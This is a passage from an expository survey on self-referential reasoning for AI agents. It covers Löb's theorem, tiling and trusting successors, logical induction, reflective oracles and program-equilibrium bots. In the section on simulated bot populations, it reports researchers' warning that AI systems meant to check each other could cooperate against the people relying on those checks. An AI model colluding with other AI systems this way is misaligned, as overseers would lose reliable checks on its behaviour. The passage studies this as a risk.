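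Starting with a stronger system only delays the end of the chain of successors. A parent could begin with a system that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest, but its child would have to use one particular Tₙ, and n is finite. Each rewrite would also make a supposedly self-improving agent worse at mathematics, because the parent can prove things that the child cannot, including the consistency of the child's system.

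### The procrastination paradox

What would happen if the agent simply trusted its later self? Fallenstein and Soares give an example that does not depend on formal proofs. An agent wants to press a button at some point and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons:

1. Suppose I do nothing now.
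2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have found an argument that I will press it later.
3. If I press the button at the next step, I have achieved my goal.
4. If I have found such an argument, its conclusion is true, so I will achieve my goal later.
5. Either way I will achieve my goal, so I can do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

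Line 4 depends on the assumption that whatever the later self proves is true. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot make this assumption about its own system, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. A method that removes the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

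Using probabilities instead of proofs does not by itself avoid the procrastination paradox. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox occurs in this system in almost the same form as in systems based on proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without a reason tend to be consistent but put tasks off forever.

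### Endless chains of trust

Another idea is an endless list of systems in which each trusts the next but has no axioms for trusting itself. T₀ has the axioms that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on. If all the systems follow the same pattern, T₀ can show that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in T₁ when every index goes up by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, so it is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

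Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A calculation can confirm this condition for any particular n. But if T₀ is based on ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can no longer shift its proofs up the list. T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition always held. It therefore proves the bizarre result that the condition fails for some n, and so that set theory is inconsistent.

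Something like this was bound to happen, because of a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that Yudkowsky (2013) reports. If each system in an endless series of extensions of standard arithmetic proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" that are larger than all of these. In such a model, "I will press the button at some step" can be true because the agent presses it at one of the extra steps, which never arrives in reality.

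The series can be sound if each system trusts the next about fewer things. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless series in which each system trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every step t, P(t) holds", where a program can check P(t) for each t. "For every step t, the AI has not destroyed the world by step t" has this form, but "I will press the button at some step" does not, because waiting a finite time can't prove it false. An agent can use this series to justify any number of rewrites.

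Comparisons of expected reward can also take the required form if later rewards count for less, with weights that add up to a finite total. The claim that an action is worth at least as much as the default is then equivalent to a list of claims about finite periods. Each compares the action's reward up to one cut-off, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, with the default's reward up to another cut-off. The method requires rewards and weights to be fractions that a program can compute, but it still covers a large class of goals.

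### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method, called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation reasons in the same system. They add a symbol κ to T. It stands for a whole number, but the axioms do not specify which one. The new system, Tκ, has an axiom for each statement φ:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

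Each agent has to prove that its action is safe for κ steps. At time 0, the parent needs to show that building the child is safe until time κ. The child starts at time 1 and acts only after proving that its action is safe until time 1 + κ. The new axiom lets the parent trust the child's conclusion with κ − 1 in place of κ, which gives safety until time 1 + (κ − 1) = κ, as required. If κ = 0, the axiom does not apply, but then the parent does not have to show anything about later steps.

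Tκ remains consistent if the axioms of T are true of the ordinary whole numbers. When κ = 0, the new axioms hold because they never apply. Suppose all the axioms hold when κ = n. Then everything Tκ proves is true for κ = n. When κ = n + 1, the new axioms require only that what Tκ proves is true with κ replaced by κ − 1, which is n, so they hold again. By induction, the axioms hold for every whole number κ.

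The designers can therefore conclude that the chain of agents is safe for as many steps as they like. The agents never reach this conclusion, because each knows only that its action is safe for some number of steps κ, which might be 0. It is also unclear what a belief about κ would mean. One benefit of the agents' ignorance is that an agent that has to press the button within κ steps cannot justify waiting, since κ might be 0.

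To study self-modifying agents in a concrete setting, MIRI researchers designed Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect and build one another. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related form of polymorphism in the theorem prover HOL4. Their construction assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.

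### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's solution for M adds a predicate, "is assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include the following:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A and "if A then B" are assertible, then B is assertible.
- If every case B(n) is assertible, then "B(n) for every n" is assertible.

He leaves out the principle that assertible sentences are true. He also does not assume that every sentence either is or is not assertible. The final axiom is that all the other axioms are assertible.

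The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, by showing that the axioms are assertible and that each step of a proof preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem causes no problem, because the system cannot conclude from this that the theorems are true. The sentence "This sentence is not assertible" is harmless for the same reason. The system can refute it, but would reach a contradiction only if it could also infer that a false sentence is not assertible.

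The designers add one rule outside the logic: if A permits an action, then "A is assertible" permits it too. Suppose M knows that every case B(n) is provable. Then every case is assertible, so the general statement is assertible, and M may act. If M knows that A is true or provable, A is assertible either way, so M may also act.

The drawback is that M sometimes acts on a sentence it has not proved true. The designers have to rely on M's original system being sound, not just consistent. For example, ordinary arithmetic stays consistent if we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". But once that system has Weaver's predicate, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It can then prove that every sentence is assertible, so M could do anything for which a permission exists.

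Approving a second machine that acts by itself is harder, because M has to endorse all of its judgments before that machine makes them. Weaver's simple solution is to let the second machine prove theorems but not act. If it does act, he uses repeated assertibility, which requires M to prove that an action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible m₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that ...". The second machine has to prove this for m₁ − 1 layers, and the third for m₁ − 2. M can approve the second machine because M's endorsement adds the missing layer.

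Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever without reaching 0, so the m's must be nonstandard. Weaver suspects that every solution will be nonstandard in a similar way unless someone fundamentally changes the problem. The restricted series that Fallenstein and Soares describe makes such a change by giving up trust in arbitrary statements.

### Whether the Gödel machine meets the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares think that Gödel machines face this problem. A Gödel machine that considers switching to another with the same axioms cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, so it cannot prove that the new machine will choose well. It could switch to a machine with weaker axioms, but then each successor would need weaker axioms than the last.

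They also find a less obvious problem. A Gödel machine has to prove that switching to a rewrite is strictly better than letting its present proof searcher continue. But it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, and an inconsistent searcher could approve any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any proposed rewrite is better than waiting.

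The design also supports the opposite answer for some rewrites. Its target theorem compares expected rewards and includes no claim about whether the successor's proofs are true. In Schmidhuber's example of endless button-pressing, the machine can prove that constant pressing earns the maximum reward at every step. It can also prove that waiting loses at least one press, because the searcher takes time to run. So it can justify deleting the searcher even if its axioms might be inconsistent, since no rewrite it might find could make up for the lost press.

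This argument works because the machine knows the highest possible reward and the new software will never rely on another proof. Neither condition usually holds for rewrites that produce a better reasoner. The obstacle therefore affects the rewrites that would make repeated self-improvement possible, though it does not stop every rewrite by a Gödel machine.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

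Real machines can search only for proofs up to some length. For any single limit, the parent can prove line 2 despite Löb's theorem by searching through every proof the child could consider, but this again means doing all the child's work. Suppose the child considers only proofs of at most a million symbols. If one of them proves that b is safe, the parent can use it to prove the same thing. If none does, the parent's search proves that the child will never find such a proof.

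A general argument that covered every limit at once would be much cheaper. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. In one form, the theorem concerns a statement S(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose the system proves, for all sufficiently large k,

if S(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then S(k).

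The system then proves S(k) for all sufficiently large k. Löb's original argument still works because its extra steps mostly involve writing down k, which takes far fewer than k symbols. So if a parent could show in this general way that its child's short proofs are reliable, it would again have to prove everything the child might prove.

### Programs that read each other's code

The bounded theorem also has a constructive use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

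The prediction can change if each player submits a program that reads the other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then any small difference in the code would prevent cooperation. In 2022, Critch and colleagues studied a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

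Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their limit k is large enough, even though each seems to wait for the other. Let S(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If S(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes S(k) true. The system can prove this implication for every k because it follows directly from the code. By the bounded theorem, the system also proves S(k) itself for every large enough k, and both copies cooperate. DupocBot's design guarantees that a short proof of its cooperation would be correct, whereas the parent could not prove that its child's proofs were reliable.

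If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only when the other program will cooperate too. If both players use DupocBot and one switches to a program that defects against it, the remaining DupocBot also defects, and the player who switched receives 0 instead of 2.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot and both have the same limit k, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

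The two actions are symmetric in the 2026 work's proof system, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. Swapping both the actions and the programs' names turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

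If both proof searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false, and a sound system cannot prove a false statement. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

The team formalized its results in the proof assistant Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's small trusted core checks every proof, so the results do not depend on the models' reliability.

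Some matches remain undecided. One program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that another search of the same size fails. Such a proof would show that the system can prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length up to about k. Whether it can is an open problem about the length of proofs. When proof length is unlimited, a program can avoid the problem by moving to a stronger system, as with the parent in T₇. Raising the limit on DupocBot's search might also help, but if both programs share the limit, this also enlarges the search that DupocBot must prove will fail.

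Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which eight such programs competed and the more successful ones spread. Every population ended in full cooperation when the undecided cases went one way, and 95.9 percent did when those cases went the other way. In further experiments, programs had only partial information about their opponents, and they generally cooperated more when they had more information. The researchers see this partly as a warning, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another could cooperate against the people who rely on those checks.

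### Whether the obstacle matters for real agents

One objection is that real agents will not decide what to do by searching for formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they argue that it is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence. They also expect similar problems in systems that do not use proofs, and cite Christiano's probabilistic system, where the procrastination paradox returns.

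This reply's point about other systems is the stronger one, because the button argument assumes only that the later self's conclusions are true. Its point about source code is less convincing for systems built on neural networks, whose behavior depends mostly on learned weights that nobody knows how to describe with axioms.

Critics in online discussions have also pointed out that programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, although no general method can do this for every program. They ask whether an agent could just require a safety proof for each change to its code. Defenders answer that the tiling problem starts from this proposal. The difficulty arises when the changed agent will use the same method to approve actions or further changes. Defenders add that an agent making a billion changes needs extremely high confidence in each one, which informal reasoning is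 unlikely to provide.

A simpler option is for the agent to rewrite everything except its proof checker and its rule for accepting changes, much as Weaver suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The coding agents that test their rewrites already keep their acceptance rules and benchmarks fixed. The agent then never has to approve a new checker or rule, but the old ones limit which improvements it can accept.

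*Embedded Agency* notes that even the formal methods that work apply only to limited decision procedures, such as looking for an option above some threshold instead of the best one. Later work has partly moved from proof to probability. The posts collected under LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* include one that attempts probabilistic tiling and another on why tiling is hard for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

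Research on self-improvement still cites the obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) lists it among the difficulties that agents face when they verify more capable successors or delegate to them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a consistent system cannot fully certify its successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead of exact verification. To establish that trust, a system would need an accurate model of how it processes information, makes errors and responds to changes in itself.

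## Probabilities in place of proof: logical induction and reflective oracles

A theorem prover can only add a sentence to its list of theorems or leave it off. An agent that reasons with probabilities can instead give the liar sentence a probability of 0.5. This helps only if the agent can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

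### Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. Someone may know the program but not its input, which depends on a coin toss. Or she may know that the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked out the answer. She can learn how the coin landed only by observing it, but she can work out the digit by reasoning, and her uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty.

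Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact, such as the value of a digit that no one has computed. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in mathematics every statement implies every true one. Anyone who follows this rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good discussed this problem in 1950.

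The usual argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. A person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take a sure profit from anyone who has not, so only a person who knew all of mathematics would be safe.

### Probabilities that are almost right about themselves

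Write P(S) for the probability that an agent gives to the sentence S, and suppose that the agent's language can also mention P. If the agent knew its own probabilities exactly, the diagonal lemma would produce a new liar sentence:

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5.

P(G) has no consistent value. If P(G) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.5 or more, the agent would be certain of that, so P(G) would be 0.

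The system that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013 avoids the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small error. For every sentence S and all fractions a and b, it requires that

if a < P(S) < b, then P(a < P(⌜S⌝) < b) = 1.

If P(G) is 0.5, the agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But 0.5 is not strictly between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.6, so the requirement never makes the agent certain which side of 0.5 the value falls on. The agent can give "P(G) is below 0.5" a probability of 0.5, the same probability it gives G, without contradiction.

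To show that the requirement can hold for all sentences at once, the proof takes any assignment of probabilities that respects logic and forms the set of all assignments that describe it correctly, within the permitted error. The average of any two assignments in the set is also in the set. If a sequence of assignments approaches a limit, and assignments that describe them also approach a limit, then the second limit correctly describes the first. Given these two properties, an extension of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly. The second property would fail at borderline values such as 0.5 if the agent had to know its probabilities exactly.

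Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that matches truth exactly, whereas P matches the agent's own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfect. However, no program can calculate P, because P gives 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes, and no program that always halts can tell those two groups apart.

### Sentences as shares

Logical induction replaces the one ideal assignment with an infinite series of approximations that a program can calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a stock market. On day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 means a probability of 75 percent.

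Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have listed everything that standard arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to give high prices to future theorems, and low prices to sentences the process will refute, well before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a program that tries to profit from bad prices. Each day it produces a trading strategy, which turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. A trader can also sell shares it does not own, receiving the price now and owing $1 if the sentence is true. The traders here are efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

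A trader exploits the market if its possible wealth grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. An outcome is possible if it follows from an assignment of truth values that basic logic allows, given the theorems published so far. Suppose a sentence costs $0.40 every day and its negation costs $0.45. A trader can buy one share of each for $0.85, and one must pay $1, so the trader earns $0.15 a day without risk. A trader that buys a share in some unproved conjecture every day does not exploit the market, because its possible losses also grow without limit.

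A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) show in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this condition makes the price of each sentence converge. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high forever.

The condition also makes the reasoner rely on statistics when it has no better method. Suppose that a tenth of the later digits of π are 7s and that no efficient method can predict which ones. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed near 0.15, a trader could profit by selling a share every day, because only about one share in ten would pay out. The price therefore approaches 0.10.

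### Finding prices that leave nothing to gain

The prices on a given day have to withstand the day's trades, but the trades depend on the prices, so there could easily be no prices that work. For example, a trader that buys a sentence whenever its price is below 0.5 and sells it otherwise will trade at every price.

The definition of a trader prevents this by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 must then place no order at some price in between. The argument for many sentences at once uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at 1 or sells it at 0, and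 none of these can earn a profit. The algorithm tries sets of prices one after another until it finds one close enough to this fixed point.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one trader, which takes more of them into account each day. If the algorithm only added up their orders, one trader's huge losses could offset another's gains. It therefore gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that might exceed it. Each trader appears in copies with larger and larger budgets, and the larger a copy's budget, the less it counts, so that the total possible loss stays finite. Since the combined trader never gains more than a fixed amount, no efficient trader can gain without limit at limited risk.

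This procedure lets a reasoner use methods that its designers never thought of. If any efficient program can spot a particular pattern in arithmetic, a trader that uses this program is on the list, and it makes money until the prices reflect the pattern. In one sense the designers supplied every method in advance, but only by listing all possible programs.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. Consider a trader that orders 0.5 − p shares of χₙ when the price is p, with a negative number meaning a sale:

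| Price of χₙ | χₙ is | Order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | true | buy 0.10 shares | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 |
| 0.49 | true | buy 0.01 shares | 0.01 × 0.51 ≈ 0.005 |
| 0.50 | false | none | 0 |
| 0.51 | false | sell 0.01 shares | 0.01 × 0.51 ≈ 0.005 |
| 0.60 | false | sell 0.10 shares | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 |

None of these trades loses money once the deductive process settles χₙ. The process eventually settles every χₙ, because a program computes the prices and arithmetic can prove the output of any program that halts. To limit its risk in the meantime, the trader stops trading whenever more than a dollar is tied up in unsettled bets. If the price stayed at any value other than 0.5, such as 0.4 or 0.6, or kept returning to it, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The price of χₙ therefore approaches 0.5 as n grows.

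A trader cannot reliably exploit a price of exactly 0.50, even though χₙ is then false and each share sold would earn 0.50. A trader that sells at 0.50 has to sell nearly as much at 0.4999999, where χₙ is true and each share sold loses about 0.50. The market can put the price on either side of 0.50 by a margin too small for the trader to react to.

χₙ also cannot be true on, say, 80 percent of days in the long run, because a trader could then profit by buying it every day at about 0.50. The traders can predict the truth of χₙ no better than a fair coin toss.

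### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three general results about self-reference:

- **Self-knowledge.** If the price of a sentence today is clearly between a and b, the price of "this sentence's price today is between a and b" is close to 1. If it is clearly outside, the price is close to 0. The margin needed for "clearly" shrinks toward zero over time.
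- **Paradox resistance.** If a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below p, its price approaches p. The sentence χₙ is the case where p is 0.5.
- **Self-trust.** Suppose that the price of a sentence on some later day will be above 0.9. Given this supposition, the inductor's present probability for the sentence is at least about 0.9. The same holds for other values.

Self-trust also needs a small margin of error, as shown by a sentence that is true exactly when its price next week is below 0.5. If next week's price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so its probability given such a price should be 0. Self-trust without a margin would require that probability to be at least 0.5. The theorem avoids this contradiction by using a condition that takes effect gradually around the threshold.

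Self-trust is weaker than trust in all one's own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out, because it allows that the later self may be wrong. But it does not remove the Löbian obstacle for an agent that builds successors. The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own later prices, and such an agent also has to judge which actions its successor will take.

Gödel's second theorem prevents arithmetic from proving its own consistency, but an inductor can learn from experience to expect no contradiction in proofs up to a given length. Let f be any function that a program can calculate, however fast it grows. The price on day n of "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The price of "arithmetic is consistent", which sets no limit on length, approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because arithmetic can neither prove nor refute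 it.

Inductors learn about other formal systems in the same way. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor based on arithmetic comes to expect no contradiction of length f(n) from it. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent systems, the inductor learns to recognize them as inconsistent, often long before anyone could find the contradictions. But it can still be misled about soundness. For example, adding "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic gives a system that is consistent but unsound, and the inductor would come to expect no contradiction from that system either.

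Halting works similarly. If an efficient program lists machines that all halt, then by about day n the inductor learns to expect the nth machine to halt, even if that machine runs for far longer than that. If the machines run forever and arithmetic cannot prove it, the inductor never becomes certain that they do, but it learns to give almost no probability to the nth machine halting within f(n) steps, for any computable function f.

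An inductor can also adopt new axioms. The price of S given A is the price of "S and A" divided by the price of A, and the prices calculated this way also form a logical inductor for the system with A added. One could begin with no mathematical axioms and add those of arithmetic as if they were evidence. The inductor's prices before an axiom is added then give some indication of whether it is likely to cause a contradiction, which a formal system alone cannot provide.

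Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using a logical inductor's prices in programs that read each other's code. DupocBot needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but a program with a logical inductor could assign a probability to that cooperation and revise it while the search for a proof continued.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price at random for the first billion days and then follow the algorithm, and the result would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the prices on any particular day are good, and the known bounds on how fast prices improve are poor.

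The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it has to simulate an ever longer list of traders and search through possible prices for all the sentences they trade. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as theoretically interesting but impractical. It cannot focus on the sentences that matter for a decision either, so an agent that needed the 87,653rd digit of π could not direct it to work on that digit.

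A logical inductor can learn that a statement holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on, yet fail to approach certainty that it holds for every whole number, as the example of consistency shows. No computable method can approach certainty for every such statement if its probabilities also become logically consistent in the limit.

### Machines that ask about each other

A logical inductor has more computing time than any trader it has to withstand. When two equally powerful agents try to predict each other, neither has this advantage. If each simulates the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

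In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 for machines that can toss coins and ask a shared oracle about each other. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the version for machines that output 0 or 1. A query consists of a machine, an input and a threshold p. The oracle answers "yes" if the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

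Some machines may never halt, so their probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs in some fixed way and answers accordingly.

A machine can narrow down another machine's probabilities by querying the oracle repeatedly. It first asks whether a probability is above 0.5, then asks about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. It gives the oracle the other machine's description and never runs that machine, which avoids the regress.

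### The machine that does the opposite

Let a machine ask the oracle, "Is my probability of outputting 1 above 0.5?" If the answer is "yes", it outputs 0, and if the answer is "no", it outputs 1. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong about this machine. The table shows what happens if the oracle answers at random:

| Chance of answering "yes" | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Correct answer |
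|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | "yes" |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | "no" |
| 1 | 0 | "no" |

If the oracle answered "yes" with probability 0.3, the machine would output 1 with probability 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the oracle should have answered "yes" every time. Only a probability of 0.5 is consistent, because it puts the machine exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may give either answer. If the machine asked about a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" with probability 0.2.

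Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can meet these requirements for all machines at once. A candidate oracle is an infinite list of probabilities, one for each query. The list determines how every machine behaves, which in turn determines which answers are correct. Each candidate therefore leads to a set of acceptable lists, in which the entry for a query is 1, 0 or, at the threshold, anything in between. Because the acceptable entries pass from 0 to 1 without a gap, a version of Kakutani's theorem applies here too, and some list belongs to the set it leads to. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria, in which each player does as well as possible given what the others do.

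### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game who learn each other's strategies by Bayes' rule eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. This requires, roughly, that each player gives the other players' actual strategies some probability from the start, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet because a player's best response may lie outside the set of strategies that the others consider. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example that meets it, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round and defect from then on, or defect permanently as soon as the other player defects. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. But the set leaves out almost every other strategy, and later work by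 John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, suggested that no rich set could meet the condition.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, build a set from all the strategies that machines can follow using one reflective oracle. The set contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are unsure which strategy in the set they face.

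The best responses belong to the set because of how the oracle treats ties. A player can estimate the values V(a) and V(b) of two actions to any accuracy, but no finite calculation can confirm that they are exactly equal. The player therefore describes to the oracle a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ (V(a) − V(b) + 1),

where the values lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether this probability is above 0.5. If V(a) is 0.7 and V(b) is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the player chooses a. If the values are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good.

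Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player will lose to an opponent who learns the pattern. If the players in this model care mainly about the current round, they end up showing each side about half the time, even though they do not try to be unpredictable. When a player's two options are tied, the oracle's random output determines the choice.

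Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who do not know which game they are in, or even that other players exist. Each player uses Thompson sampling, picking a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acting for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picking again. The probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1.

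The earlier impossibility results do not apply, partly because exact ties can occur in this model. Foster and Young add small random amounts to the rewards in their games, so exact ties have probability zero and rational players never have a reason to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues allow only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary changes of this kind.

All players must also consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real people. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

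### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI is an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Computing AIXI's choices is harder than running any environment it considers, so none of those environments can contain AIXI itself or another agent like it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who does not think the game is simulating him.

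The simple repair of predicting the agent's actions and observations in the same way, as a single sequence, can fail. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can happen even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never learns this rule. Nobody knows whether such an agent would ever choose one of these sequences.

Reflective oracles offer a better repair. If the environments can consult the oracle and the agent needs only the same oracle, the agent can be part of an environment that it considers. The oracles also help Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI plans all its future actions, while Self-AIXI chooses only its next action, picking the one that looks best given its prediction of what it will do later. Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's actual policy was among those it considered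 possible for itself. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of policies for which this is true. The proof that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI still depends on another technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold.

Predicting one's own actions can also change which action looks best. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider agents that have beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, AIXI would treat its choice as independent of its opponent's and defect. The self-predicting agent treats its choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it expects to do better by cooperating.

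The agents need not be exact copies or read each other's code. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, because one program can describe what the agents have in common. An agent that favors short descriptions therefore expects some similarity between itself and others. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition while considering all computable universes. They prove that the agents' behavior approaches an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a choice should count as evidence in this way, and orthodox causal decision theory would still recommend defecting.

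### Prediction with part of a pattern

Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, combines every computable hypothesis about a sequence and gives more weight to simpler ones. The resulting predictor is not computable, so it cannot be one of those hypotheses. Giving the predictor and its hypotheses an ordinary oracle does not help, because the predictor then needs a stronger oracle than the hypotheses do. The parent that reasons in T₇ and can approve only a child that reasons in T₆ has a similar problem. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the same class as its hypotheses.

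Kusum uses this to solve a problem about incomplete patterns. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore and colleagues had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this simple pattern.

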